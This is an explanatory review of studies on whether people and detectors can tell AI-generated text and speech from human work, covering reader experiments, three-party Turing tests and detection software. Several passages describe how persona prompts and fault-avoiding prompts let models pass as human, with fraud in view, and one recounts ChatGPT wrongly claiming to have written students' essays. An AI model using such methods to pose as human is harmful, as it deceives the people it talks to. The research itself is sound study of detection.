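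Four of the nine readers either didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. In the first batch, they flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human-written ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. They still rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5. The five who often used models for writing and editing caught 93% of the machine-written articles in the same batch and wrongly flagged 3–4% of the human-written ones.

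Those five then judged the other four batches, which included paraphrased text and articles by a model instructed to seem human. Russell and colleagues found that the majority vote of the five was wrong about one of 300 articles, a machine-written one that it missed. The vote didn't flag any of the 150 human-written articles, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2%. Those articles were all professionally edited journalism, though, and the rate could be higher for student essays.

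The team first tested five people, and the one who edited model output every day was almost perfect at telling the two apart. It then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, who did about as well. Relevant experience explains this better than luck does, but the five skilled readers were found in a way that can't show how common the skill is.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 native speakers of nine languages, all of whom research or work with language models. Their average accuracy on 8,778 examples was 87.6%, but it varied widely between datasets. Readers were right 99.6% of the time on answers from a Chinese question-and-answer site when GPT-4o had written the machine version, but only 50.7% of the time on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50.1% on tweets in Arabic dialects. Many of the datasets had only one reader, so a low score could be due to the reader as well as the text.

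Wang and colleagues set out to find the upper limit of people's ability to tell the two apart, and some conditions made the task easier. The machine versions often contained bullet points and the asterisks and hash signs that models use for formatting. The human versions were often plain blocks of text, possibly because formatting was lost when people collected them. This difference helps readers in an experiment, but a fraudster could easily delete the formatting.

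### Format, length, genre and prompt

The main results are as follows. The figures for Russell and colleagues' individual readers combine recall and false-positive rates into a single accuracy.

| Study | Readers | Texts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Clark and colleagues | 780 online workers | Stories, news, recipes | 50–58% |
| Jakesch and colleagues | General participants | Personal profiles and applications | 50–52% |
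| Kalashnikova and colleagues | 214 people | 10 genres | 59% |
| Milička and colleagues, no feedback | Czech speakers | Pairs of 100-word passages | 55% |
| Milička and colleagues, feedback | Czech speakers | Pairs of 100-word passages | 65% |
| Russell and colleagues, little or no writing with models | 4 people | Articles, first batch | 52% |
| Russell and colleagues, frequent writing with models | 5 people | Articles, all batches | 91% |
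| Russell and colleagues, majority vote | The same 5 people | Articles, all batches | 99.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 19 specialists | 16 datasets, mostly in pairs | 87.6% |

The comparison within Russell and colleagues' first batch is the most informative. Both groups read the same 60 articles, one at a time, with the same instructions. One group was right about 52% of the time and the other about 95%. The difference must come from the readers, because the texts were the same for both groups.

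The way researchers present the texts still matters. Seeing a human-written and a machine-written text together is easier than judging one alone, and the standard theory of perceptual judgments gives a rough idea of how much easier. Suppose that each text seems machine-like to some degree, and that these impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for human texts and one for machine texts, with averages d standard deviations apart. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the best possible accuracies are:

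one text at a time: Φ(d/2)

one text of each kind: Φ(d/√2)

A reader who is right 59% of the time on single texts has a d of about 0.46 and would score 63% on pairs. A reader who scores 80% on single texts would score 88% on pairs. Pairing could therefore explain part of Wang and colleagues' high average, but the gain is too small to bring ordinary readers up to specialists' accuracy. In the two datasets where their readers judged single texts, they scored 50% on Arabic tweets and 80% on Russian academic summaries.

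Length seems to make little difference to people who don't know what to look for. In an informal CJR quiz, readers averaged about 60% at telling real opening sentences of news stories from ChatGPT's. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a test on his blog with eight stories of about 350 words. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that his readers couldn't reliably tell which were AI-written. In Russell and colleagues' study, inexperienced readers judged whole articles and scored 52%. Accuracy didn't rise with length across these experiments, though they differed in other ways too.

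A longer text should help readers who know the signs of machine writing. Suppose a model uses a telltale phrase at random, once every 300 words on average. A 100-word passage then has a chance of 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28%, of containing the phrase at least once. For a 900-word article, the chance is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%. The extra length doesn't help a reader who doesn't recognise the phrase.

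Genre matters in most of the studies, but the hard genres differ from study to study. Wang and colleagues' specialists found news easy and tweets hard. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) tested 203 people on text from GPT-3.5 and found lower accuracy for news (57%) than for social media comments (78%). Kalashnikova and colleagues report that structured, factual formats were easier to identify. Wang and colleagues, however, found Wikipedia among the hardest sources, and suggest that models imitate it well because their training data contains so much of it. Genre probably matters less than how closely the model's default style matches the human texts in each collection.

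Changing the prompt can make machine-generated text harder to identify, even for specialists. After the first round, Wang and colleagues had their readers write new prompts that named the faults they had noticed and asked the model to avoid them. Writing these prompts required no technical skill. The same readers then judged new text for 13 of the datasets, and their accuracy fell from 87.6% to 72.5%. Some faults remained in the new text. Chinese student essays still ordered their points from "firstly" to "finally", and Arabic tweets still ended in irrelevant hashtags and were sometimes inappropriately cheerful.

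Individually, the five readers in Russell and colleagues' study averaged about 95% on the first batch of articles and about 83% on a batch whose machine-written articles came from a newer model instructed to seem human. Their majority vote still made no mistakes on those machine-written articles. Nearly all the drop in recall came from one reader, who had flagged 87% of the machine-written articles in the first batch and flagged none in the later one. This reader had come to treat informality as a sign of a human author, and the newer model could write informally.

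### Averages and votes

A near-chance average can hide both very good readers and readers who do worse than chance. If ten people in a hundred were right 95% of the time and the rest guessed, the group would average 54.5%, which is close to chance. Several of Milička and colleagues' participants were consistently wrong, which usually means that someone can see a difference but has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

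Voting explains how Russell and colleagues' five readers got from 91% to 99.7%. If each of five judges is wrong with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five independent judges are each wrong 9% of the time, their majority vote should be wrong on less than 1% of articles, or about two in 300. The actual vote was wrong on one. Voting helps little when each judge is barely better than chance. Five independent judges who are each right 52% of the time would be right only about 54% of the time by majority vote.

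Crowds are even less useful when their members share a mistaken belief, because their errors are then no longer independent. In Lawrence's test, even 964 voters couldn't reliably sort eight stories. The strongest form of the safety argument depends on a way to tell right accusations from wrong ones, and a majority vote of ordinary readers doesn't provide it.

### Experience and feedback

The evidence is mixed on whether using language models a lot makes people better at telling machine-generated text from human writing. In *Bot or not*, people who described themselves as experts in AI did better, but those who claimed expertise in fiction didn't. Loth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between accuracy and self-reported familiarity with fake news, which would account for about 12% of the variation between people. But Milička and colleagues asked 254 Czech speakers how often they used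 language models and found no effect on accuracy.

The most likely explanation is that people learn different things from different kinds of use. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has little reason to notice its wording, but someone who edits its prose for a living has to look at the sentences, knows that a chatbot wrote them, and sees the same phrases repeatedly. This fits how Russell and colleagues divided their participants, because the inexperienced group included people who used models for tasks other than writing. Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly by randomly assigning people to one kind of use or the other.

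Milička and colleagues randomly assigned when participants got feedback. They gave GPT-4o the start of Czech texts from many genres and asked it to continue in the same style. Participants then saw about 100 words of the model's continuation beside about 100 words of the author's, and chose the one they thought a human had written. Each person judged 17 pairs, plus three attention checks. One group learned the right answer after every pair, while the other learned its results only at the end.

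The group without feedback was right 55.4% of the time and didn't improve, while the group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time and got better as it went on. In the researchers' statistical model, each further pair with feedback multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.05, so ten more pairs would take a reader from 55% accuracy to about 67%. That is a meaningful gain for a short online session, but the individual results were too noisy to show how long the improvement would continue.

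Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy, though the two groups were about equally confident on average. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most certain, and at the top of the confidence scale they did worse than guessing. With feedback, people at the top of the scale did much better. The safety argument usually relies on readers feeling sure that something is off, but in people who have never checked their answers, that feeling may be a worse guide than chance.

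Practice seems to help readers much less when they aren't told the correct answers. Kalashnikova and colleagues found a learning effect of only 0.1–0.2%, too small to matter. In Loth and colleagues' data, scores improved over the first 15–20 judgments but fell after about 30, a decline they attribute to fatigue.

### Why good prose fools readers

Ease of reading, the cue at the centre of the fluency argument, misled Milička and colleagues' participants most. Before guessing which of two texts was human, participants said which was easier to read, and they picked the machine's text about 70% of the time. But they also tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. When they found the human text easier, the odds of a correct answer were almost eight times as high in the group without feedback, and still more than three times as high in the group with feedback.

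So these readers did perceive a difference in fluency, but they usually found the machine's text easier to read, the opposite of what they expected. Someone who always took the easier text to be the machine's would have been right about 70% of the time, which is better than the average for the group that had feedback.

The effect may differ in size for other texts. The human passages included unpolished material, such as speech and internet writing, while GPT-4o's were largely grammatical. Current models also write more densely in some settings, which could make their text harder to read than a person's. But other experiments point to the same misconception. In Russell and colleagues' study, inexperienced readers expected people to write more grammatically than machines, while experienced readers knew that people make more mistakes. Among Milička and colleagues' participants who received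 no feedback, those who agreed that AI produces grammatical text told human and machine text apart better than those who disagreed.

A model can also write badly on request. According to Milička and colleagues, Fleckenstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether new and experienced teachers could tell machine-written essays from student essays in English as a foreign language. Both groups were overconfident. The new teachers generally couldn't identify the machine's essays. The experienced teachers did slightly better when the essays were good but failed when they were poor, apparently because they didn't expect a machine to produce weak work.

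The experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study used more specific cues. They knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word. They also noticed formulaic structures, vaguely optimistic conclusions, and the use of varied verbs such as "notes" and "explains" where a journalist would repeat "says". By ordinary standards, the varied version is at least as fluent. But such knowledge can go out of date or fail to transfer to another model. One reader who relied heavily on vocabulary did worse on text from Claude, whose overused words were unfamiliar, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written articles in that batch.

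Wang and colleagues' specialists also relied mainly on differences such as the lack of concrete and local detail, rather than on bad grammar. They did find one plain failure of fluency. Responses in other languages sometimes slipped into English, and Japanese text sometimes contained Chinese or Korean, mostly in less capable models. A native speaker would notice this immediately, but it doesn't happen often enough to make smaller languages safe in general, as the 55% score for Czech indicates.

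A reader who judges a single text by an accurate list of cues can give a sensible reason for an answer and still be wrong. According to the notes to *Text editions*, Lancaster University's public test on hotel reviews, people also write polished, repetitive and formulaic prose, and a prompt can remove these features from a model's text.

### Preferring machine text

The experiments offer little evidence that people dislike machine prose. Such a dislike could protect them even if they never identified the source, because they would stop reading or refuse to be persuaded. In the first part of Sears and Weisberg's study, each participant read one of six short stories, three by a person and three by ChatGPT. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that the 1,682 participants rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for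 engagement. However many people read them, six stories are a small sample of fiction, and three stories by other authors might have been rated higher than ChatGPT's.

The researchers also told each participant who had written the story, sometimes falsely. People gave higher ratings to stories labelled as human-written, whoever had actually written them. Machine-written stories with that label received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

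Other studies have also found that readers judge text less favourably when they believe a machine wrote it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues tested rephrased texts, news summaries and persuasive writing. Their raters couldn't distinguish human from machine versions without labels, but favoured the ones labelled human by more than 30%. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants that found the same bias. These effects depend on what the researchers told people, so they can't protect a reader who gets no label.

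Wang and colleagues measured preference and recognition in the same readers, but there were only ten of them. They preferred the human text about half the time. Where they recognised it almost every time, as with Chinese essays, they generally preferred it. Where recognition was moderate or poor, they chose the machine text at least two-thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that readers are biased towards fellow humans, which the labelling experiments make plausible. The quality of the text could also explain the link, since a shallow, repetitive machine essay is both easier to recognise and less enjoyable. Readers also rejected some human texts on merit. On emotional questions, most of the Chinese readers preferred the machine's answers, partly because some of the human ones were mean.

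### Suspicion when nobody asks

Every accuracy figure so far comes from people who knew that some of the texts might be machine-written. Nobody reading a friend's apology is asked to rate whether a human wrote it. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar (2026) studied how people react without that warning. In PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, Molnar says he was motivated by how constantly academics talk about suspected AI use, which made him wonder whether academics were living in a bubble.

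Zhu and Molnar ran two online experiments in which they showed more than 1,300 people in the United States AI-generated personal messages, such as an apology. In the first experiment, 647 participants read an email. The researchers told one group that a human had definitely written it, another that AI definitely had, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about its origin, as in everyday life.

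In Molnar's account for the University of Michigan, people who knew that AI had written a message called the sender lazy and insincere, while those who believed that a person had written the same words found the sender genuine and thoughtful. People who were told nothing about who wrote the message were just as positive as those who were told that a person had written it.

This measures suspicion indirectly, through impressions of the sender, but the inference is reasonable. Let H be the average impression among people who believe the message is human, A the average among those who know it is AI-generated, and N the average among those with no information. If a share s of the last group privately assumed AI and judged accordingly, then

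N = (1 − s)H + sA, so s = (H − N) / (H − A)

When N is about equal to H, s is about zero. This method would miss a mild suspicion that didn't affect anyone's opinion of the sender. The messages were also hypothetical, and people might look harder at a real message from their own sister.

Experiments that ask people to judge authorship probably overstate how often they would notice machine-written text in daily life, because the task itself prompts them to question each text. The share of machine-written messages that people catch is roughly the share they question multiplied by their recall on those messages. If readers had the 93% recall of Russell and colleagues' experienced group but questioned only one message in twenty, they would catch fewer than 5% of the machine-written ones. Experienced readers may question more messages, but using AI to write doesn't seem to be enough to make people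 suspicious. QOSHE's *Most people can’t tell when a personal text message is written* (2026), a copy of an article by Molnar, reports that most participants didn't consider that a message might be AI-generated, even when they used AI for their own writing.

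## Whether people can tell in live conversation

In typed chat, models given a suitable character to play have passed for human at least as often as real people, but in speech most listeners can still tell when they are hearing a machine. Conversation should be harder for a machine than producing a finished text, because the other person can ask a follow-up question, change the subject or type nonsense to see how it responds. This tests how well the machine adapts as well as how fluent it is.

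### How the three-party test works

In the simplest, two-party version of the Turing test, a judge chats with one partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) ran this version with five-minute chats, and judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same judges took real people for human. If they had done so 70% of the time (an invented figure), they would have been able to see some difference.

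Turing's original design has three parties, so the judge compares a person and a machine directly. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*.

1. The software matches two participants and makes one the judge and the other a witness. A machine is the second witness.
2. The judge sees two chat windows side by side and writes first in each. Both witnesses try to convince the judge that they are human, and neither can see the other's chat.
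3. Everyone sends one message at a time, of up to 300 characters. The software delays the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that they don't arrive suspiciously fast.
4. After five minutes at most, the judge picks one witness as the human, rates their own confidence and gives a reason.

The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

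A machine can win more than half the time because judges rely on their own ideas of how people and chatbots behave. If a judge expects people to be casual and slightly unhelpful, a real person who answers politely in full sentences may lose to a model that types "idk lol". If judges' impressions follow the same kind of bell curve as readers' impressions of paired texts, a win rate of 73% means that the machine seems more humanlike than the person by about 0.87 standard deviations on average. Judges who produce that figure are detecting a real difference but misreading it, since they would be right 73% of the time if they reversed every verdict.

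### The five-minute results

Jones and Bergen tested 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers, and registered their hypotheses before each study. Each participant played four rounds as judge and four as witness, without learning the results. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages. The win rates were:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
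|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA is a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen included it to check that judges were paying attention, since a judge who clicked at random would pick it as the human half the time. Judges picked it 23% of the time, and not only out of gullibility. Some thought it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, which again shows how much their judgment depends on what they expect a machine to be like.

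GPT-4.5 with the persona beat the human witnesses by a statistically significant margin in both groups. LLaMa beat them only among the online workers. Its 45% win rate among the undergraduates was close enough to 50% that the difference could have been due to chance.

Jones and Bergen cite earlier three-party tests that had the opposite result. In studies by Restrepo Echavarría and by Temtsin and colleagues, judges identified older models more than 90% of the time. Better models probably explain part of the change, but prompts affect the results of this test so much that they could also explain a good deal of it.

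### What the persona prompt changes

The persona prompt told the model to be a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. The other prompt, without a persona, told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. Both included the rules of the game, recent news and details that the human witnesses would know, such as the current psychology courses.

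GPT-4.5 had the same goal and background information with and without a persona, but adding a description of a character raised its win rate from 36% to 73%. The description changed which of its existing ways of writing the model used, since it can't have given the model a new ability to write like a person. A low win rate without a persona is therefore evidence about the model's default style, and a poor guide to what it can do.

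A fair objection is that the human witnesses got no such coaching. Jones and Bergen accept that people might have matched the model if they, too, had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This matters if the test is meant to rank humans against machines, but much less for the safety argument, because a fraudster can easily write a few sentences of instructions for the model, and the victim's real friends won't have been coached.

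In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. If so, a deceiver would at least need some feel for how people write. A later test in Finland casts doubt on that need.

### A test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish to expose the model. Models have much less Finnish than English text to learn from, and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. Finns also use AI a lot, so they might recognise its habits. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

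The two researchers had a model write the persona. They described the experiment to it and asked for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The prompt described a Finnish student or employee aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone. It called for incomplete sentences, small hesitations and the occasional forgotten detail. It also ruled out lists, balanced analysis and constant friendly validation, habits that usually give chatbots away. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

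In May 2026, 36 people completed games against ChatGPT 5.2. Each judge sent at least three questions, saw the human's and the model's answers side by side, and gave a verdict after every pair. At the end, 17 judges (47%) were right, 16 (44%) were wrong and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen summarise this as an identification ratio:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided) = (17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

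The ratio for the 178 verdicts on individual answers was −0.02, where 1 would mean that every judge was right and 0 is what guessing would give.

The small number of games weakens this result. The 33 judges who reached a decision were right 52% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 67%. If Finnish judges were right 65% of the time, a study of this size would produce a significant difference from chance only about one time in three. The model passed because the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance, and a small sample makes that standard easier to meet. Jones and Bergen's finding for GPT-4.5 doesn't have this problem, because that model won significantly more than half of a much larger number of games.

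The judges' reasons are more informative than the overall score. Sixteen participants cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, in 23 verdicts. Two of those verdicts were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In one exchange, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness recommended buying Bitcoin at 18. The other said not to worry about what people think, and the judge called that witness human because the answer lacked a comma and used a casual verb form. Segersven and Henttonen present the exchange as an example of this cue misleading people.

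Language is usually the best way to catch a human impostor, because outsiders slip up on local ways of speaking. Judges who apply this test to a language model are looking for mistakes in what it does best. Readers of finished text make the same error when they take contractions as a sign of a human writer.

### Which questions help

In Jones and Bergen's games, judges mostly made small talk (61% of games) or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences (50%). Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges who typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for disrupting a chatbot, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions, were the most accurate. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on many descriptions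 of experiences such as being in love, which gives them material for answering questions about them.

Judges did well when they noticed how directly a witness dealt with questions, or when they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something that any AI should know, though an AI can also be prompted to feign ignorance.

In the Finnish games, judgments based on language had an identification ratio of −0.35. The ratio was 0.14 for judgments based on personal memories, tastes and feelings, and 0.29 for those based on the known limits of language models, though the last figure was not quite statistically significant. These comparisons are rough because the two researchers initially disagreed in 39% of cases about which strategy a judge had used.

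People with specialist experience may be better at detecting a model than people with only ordinary experience. Segersven and Henttonen describe a test by Segersven and Arminen in which the judges were rock climbers. The model handled climbing slang and facts well but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or training discipline. Few people could question a stranger that closely about the stranger's own life, and fewer would think to.

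### Longer chats and better judges

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 15-minute games. In it, 205 online workers played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5 and used the same persona, won 59% of its games. LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%.

LLaMa had won 65% against online workers in the shorter games, so the extra time may have helped judges a little, but a nine-point drop could easily be chance with this number of games. In the five-minute study, judges had also done better against LLaMa in games that went on longer. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but the model changed along with the time limit, so that comparison can't show whether the extra time helped. Even with three times as long, judges were right no more than half the time against either model. The Finnish games had no time limit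 and took 30 to 100 minutes, although a typical judge asked only five questions. These results are weak evidence about a relationship that lasts for weeks, in which a model would have to stay consistent about its story.

The objection that the judges were untrained is stronger. They received no feedback after each round, and Jones and Bergen didn't pay them for being right. Feedback clearly helps people judge finished texts, and people who edit model output for a living can identify it almost perfectly. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made judges reliably more accurate, but their questions about these wouldn't show which judges edited model output. Jones and Bergen suggest testing experts, paying for accuracy and letting judges practise with feedback.

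Even skilled judges would probably find machine-generated text harder to recognise in chat than in articles. Five minutes of short messages contain far fewer words than a magazine article, so a model's favourite phrases have fewer chances to appear, and the persona prompt replaces the formal style that experienced readers look for. Any advantage these judges have over other people in chat would have to come from asking better questions.

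Shared background helps somewhat. The undergraduates could ask each other about campus slang or where to get lunch, and they beat the online workers with nearly every type of question. They still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students 69% of the time.

### Timing and voice in speech

Typed tests leave out a large part of fluidity. Participants took turns to send whole messages, software set the machine's delay, and the Finnish judges saw both answers at once. Nobody could trail off, interrupt, or murmur "mm-hm" while the other person was talking. The linguist Emily Bender says in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that people can hear a smile over the radio but have to infer it in a text message.

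People often leave only about a fifth of a second between turns in conversation, so a listener who waited for silence before preparing a reply would regularly be late. Listeners instead predict the points where a speaker could reasonably stop. According to Tufts Now's *Researchers discover why AI does a poor job* (2024), a language model working from transcribed conversations was far worse than people at finding these points. The researchers blamed its training data, which contains a lot of writing and very little transcribed talk. That 2024 result came from transcripts, and a system that hears the speaker's voice has more information.

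Models also have trouble with the wording of spoken conversation. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter, 2025) compared real conversations with model-written ones. The models' speakers echoed each other too much, and more so as the conversation went on. They often misused the small words that coordinate talk, such as "okay" and "oh", and their openings and closings were unlike real ones. Readers didn't consistently take the model-written transcripts for real. Bietti expects better models to narrow the gap but thinks key differences will probably remain (*Why ChatGPT is bad at imitating people*, Norwegian SciTech News, 2025).

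Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of speech in *Human or Machine?*. They recorded volunteers talking to nine speech-to-speech systems and collected matching conversations between people. Then 397 participants listened to recordings of 20 to 60 seconds in English or Chinese and made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was human.

Listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time in English and between 10% and 23% in Chinese, compared with 87% and 70% for real people. On the main test set, they correctly identified the systems as machines 84% of the time, but also mistook people for machines 30% of the time. Listeners who were most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar.

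Li and colleagues also had text-to-speech software read out prepared dialogues, some adapted from real conversations and others written by GPT-4o. Listeners took these for human about 36% of the time, compared with 16% for the speech-to-speech systems. The artificial voice is evidently a large part of what gives machines away, since even dialogues adapted from real conversations were usually recognized as artificial. But the lower rate for systems that had to respond to a live partner suggests that the voice isn't the whole explanation.

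Graduate students rated the recordings on 18 features to find out what identified the systems as machines. The systems came close to people on memory, logic and pronunciation. They scored poorly on rhythm, intonation, hesitation, breathing and emotional tone, and tended to agree too eagerly. A system told about a five-day trip around Korea, for instance, might praise the idea extravagantly. The ratings need some caution, because three experts who knew which speakers were machines revised 29% of them, by an average of two points on a five-point scale. The experts' expectations of how a machine sounds may have influenced the scores, a problem that doesn't affect the listeners' verdicts.

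The experiment didn't test live timing. Li and colleagues evened out the pauses so that network delays wouldn't reveal the systems, and removed many human conversations with interruptions because many systems couldn't interrupt in the same way. Both steps made the machines harder to spot, but listeners still mostly spotted them. On a real call, awkward delays and the lack of overlapping speech would give a person more clues.

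There are two reasons not to rely on this gap. The systems date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may sound better. Their prompts were also much less detailed than the persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's study. Some assigned a role, such as the caller's mother or a taxi driver, and some asked the system to sound more human, but none described a character and way of talking in detail. Without such a description, GPT-4.5 lost most of its typed games. A persona could probably make a speech system less formal and less eager to agree, though it may do less to fix flat intonation or a lack of audible breathing.

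## How well software can tell the two apart

The best detectors now catch about 97% of fully machine-written documents and wrongly flag about one human-written document in 10,000. Most readers are far less accurate, although the five practised readers who voted on magazine articles came close. Software does much worse on text that a person and a model wrote together, or that someone has rewritten to hide its origin. Where researchers can inspect the cues it uses, most aren't failures of fluency.

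### Scoring predictability

The simplest detectors measure the average surprisal of a text and flag the text if that average is too low. With a cut-off of 2 bits per word, such a detector would flag writer A's sentence about fresh bread (1.25 bits) and pass writer B's about burnt hair (3.5 bits). But people often write sentences like A's, so the method needs long texts and a cautious cut-off.

Odd subjects are another problem. If somebody asks a model why peanut butter goes well with feathers, the detector sees only the answer, and the feathers make it look surprising. Binoculars, a free detector from 2024, corrects for this with two language models:

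score = (average surprisal of the text to model 1) / (average surprisal of model 1's predictions to model 2)

The denominator measures how hard it is to guess the next word at each point in the text. Suppose, using invented figures, that the feather answer averages 4 bits of surprisal and its denominator is 5, which gives a score of 0.8. A customer's complaint about bank charges averages 3.3 bits and its denominator is 3, which gives 1.1. A cut-off based on surprisal alone would wrongly flag the complaint, which has the lower surprisal. Binoculars flags low ratios, so a cut-off of 0.9 would get both right.

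Fast-DetectGPT, another free program, samples many alternative wordings of a text and compares their probability with the original's, according to Russell and colleagues. Machine-written text tends to be more probable than its variants, because the model that wrote it was choosing likely words.

Neither method needs labelled examples, but both depend on machine text being predictable to the models doing the scoring. That assumption is weaker now than it was for GPT-2, because the leading models' recent prose contains rare word pairs. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li tested seven detectors, including these two, on subjects and models the detectors hadn't encountered. At a fixed false-positive rate, the seven had poor recall.

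### Learning from paired examples

A trained classifier is a neural network that has learned from texts labelled "human" or "machine". Each human text is usually paired with a machine-written text on the same subject and of about the same length. Without this pairing, a network trained on human restaurant reviews and machine-written essays could score perfectly just by detecting whether a text is about restaurants.

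Pangram is a commercial classifier that detects machine-generated text. Its developers use a procedure called hard-negative mining, which reduces false positives in particular. After each round of training, they look for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags, add more examples like them and train it again. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) claims 99% accuracy for an early version, but the company ran that test itself, comparing its own product with its competitors'.

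Pangram doesn't calculate surprisal, so it can flag a text full of unlikely words if models tend to use those words. Its results come without reasons. GPTZero, a competitor, is harder to classify because descriptions of it differ. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, says it relies on surprisal and on how much surprisal varies through a text, while Russell and colleagues describe a classifier that runs sentence by sentence.

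A classifier's obvious weakness is text unlike its training examples. In *Decoding the AI Pen*, Abdali, Anarfi and colleagues (2024) reported that detectors trained on one model's output tended to do worse on another's, and doubted that anyone could easily collect a large and varied enough training set. Their view now looks too pessimistic for commercial detectors.

Abdali and colleagues also describe watermarking, which requires the developer's help. The developer secretly favours certain words at each step, and a program later counts them. If half the vocabulary is on the secret list at any point, a 200-token human text should contain about 100 listed tokens. With 130, the standard test gives

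z = (130 − 0.5 × 200) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 200) ≈ 4.2

A watermark count that high would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. Watermarked prose can still read well. But the developer adds the watermark, so finding one doesn't show whether ordinary machine text differs from human text.

### Asking a language model

In May 2023, a professor at a Texas university pasted his students' work into ChatGPT and asked whether ChatGPT had written it. ChatGPT said yes, though it had no way to tell, and he threatened to fail the class. One student admitted using ChatGPT, and the others eventually cleared their names.

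Three years later, the literary magazine Granta tried much the same thing. Critics had claimed that a story it published was written using AI, and Granta asked Claude whether it was. People mocked the magazine for this. The accusation didn't stand, and the story went on to win the overall Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was only a few months early, because general-purpose models can now detect AI writing about as well as specialised detectors. In an informal test of one-word verdicts in *AI Has an Eye for AI*, n8programs had found GPT-4 right 52% of the time, no better than guessing.

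Desai and colleagues' procedure is simple enough for anyone with a chatbot to copy. They gave a model one document and one prompt, with no web access and no samples for comparison. They asked it to list the document's telling features, quote a passage for each, and rate how strongly each suggested a human or machine author. The model then used this evidence to estimate the share of the prose that came from AI, from 0 to 1. They classified the document as machine-written if the estimate was at least 0.5.

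The quotations are an advantage over a bare score because an accused writer can dispute them, but they may not be the real basis for the verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it was too old for a language model to have written. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four verdicts changed on either prose or ideas, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice.

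### The failures of 2023

Detection software got its bad reputation in 2023. OpenAI released a classifier early that year and withdrew it in July, citing its "low rate of accuracy". Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools the same year, and none reached 80% accuracy and only five exceeded 70%.

The most damaging finding came from a July 2023 paper by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who tested seven detectors on essays by non-native English writers and by American students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the non-native writers' essays as machine-generated. A detector that relies on predictability would be expected to make this mistake, because people who are still learning English use common words in common combinations, which lowers surprisal.

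Later evidence suggests that the best detectors no longer have this fault, or have it to a much lesser degree. Desai and colleagues' November 2026 collection contains 657 essays by English learners. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 English documents that Desai's team was confident people had written, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. If all the learners' essays were in that set, Pangram's true false-positive rate on such essays is probably below 0.5%. This is reassuring about these two systems, but not about free tools that still work like those from 2023.

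The result also applies only to learners who write unaided. Many use a model to translate or polish their own work, and detectors often flag polished text. So learners could still face more accusations than native speakers, but because they used a tool rather than because their vocabulary is small. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

### Four detectors on the same texts

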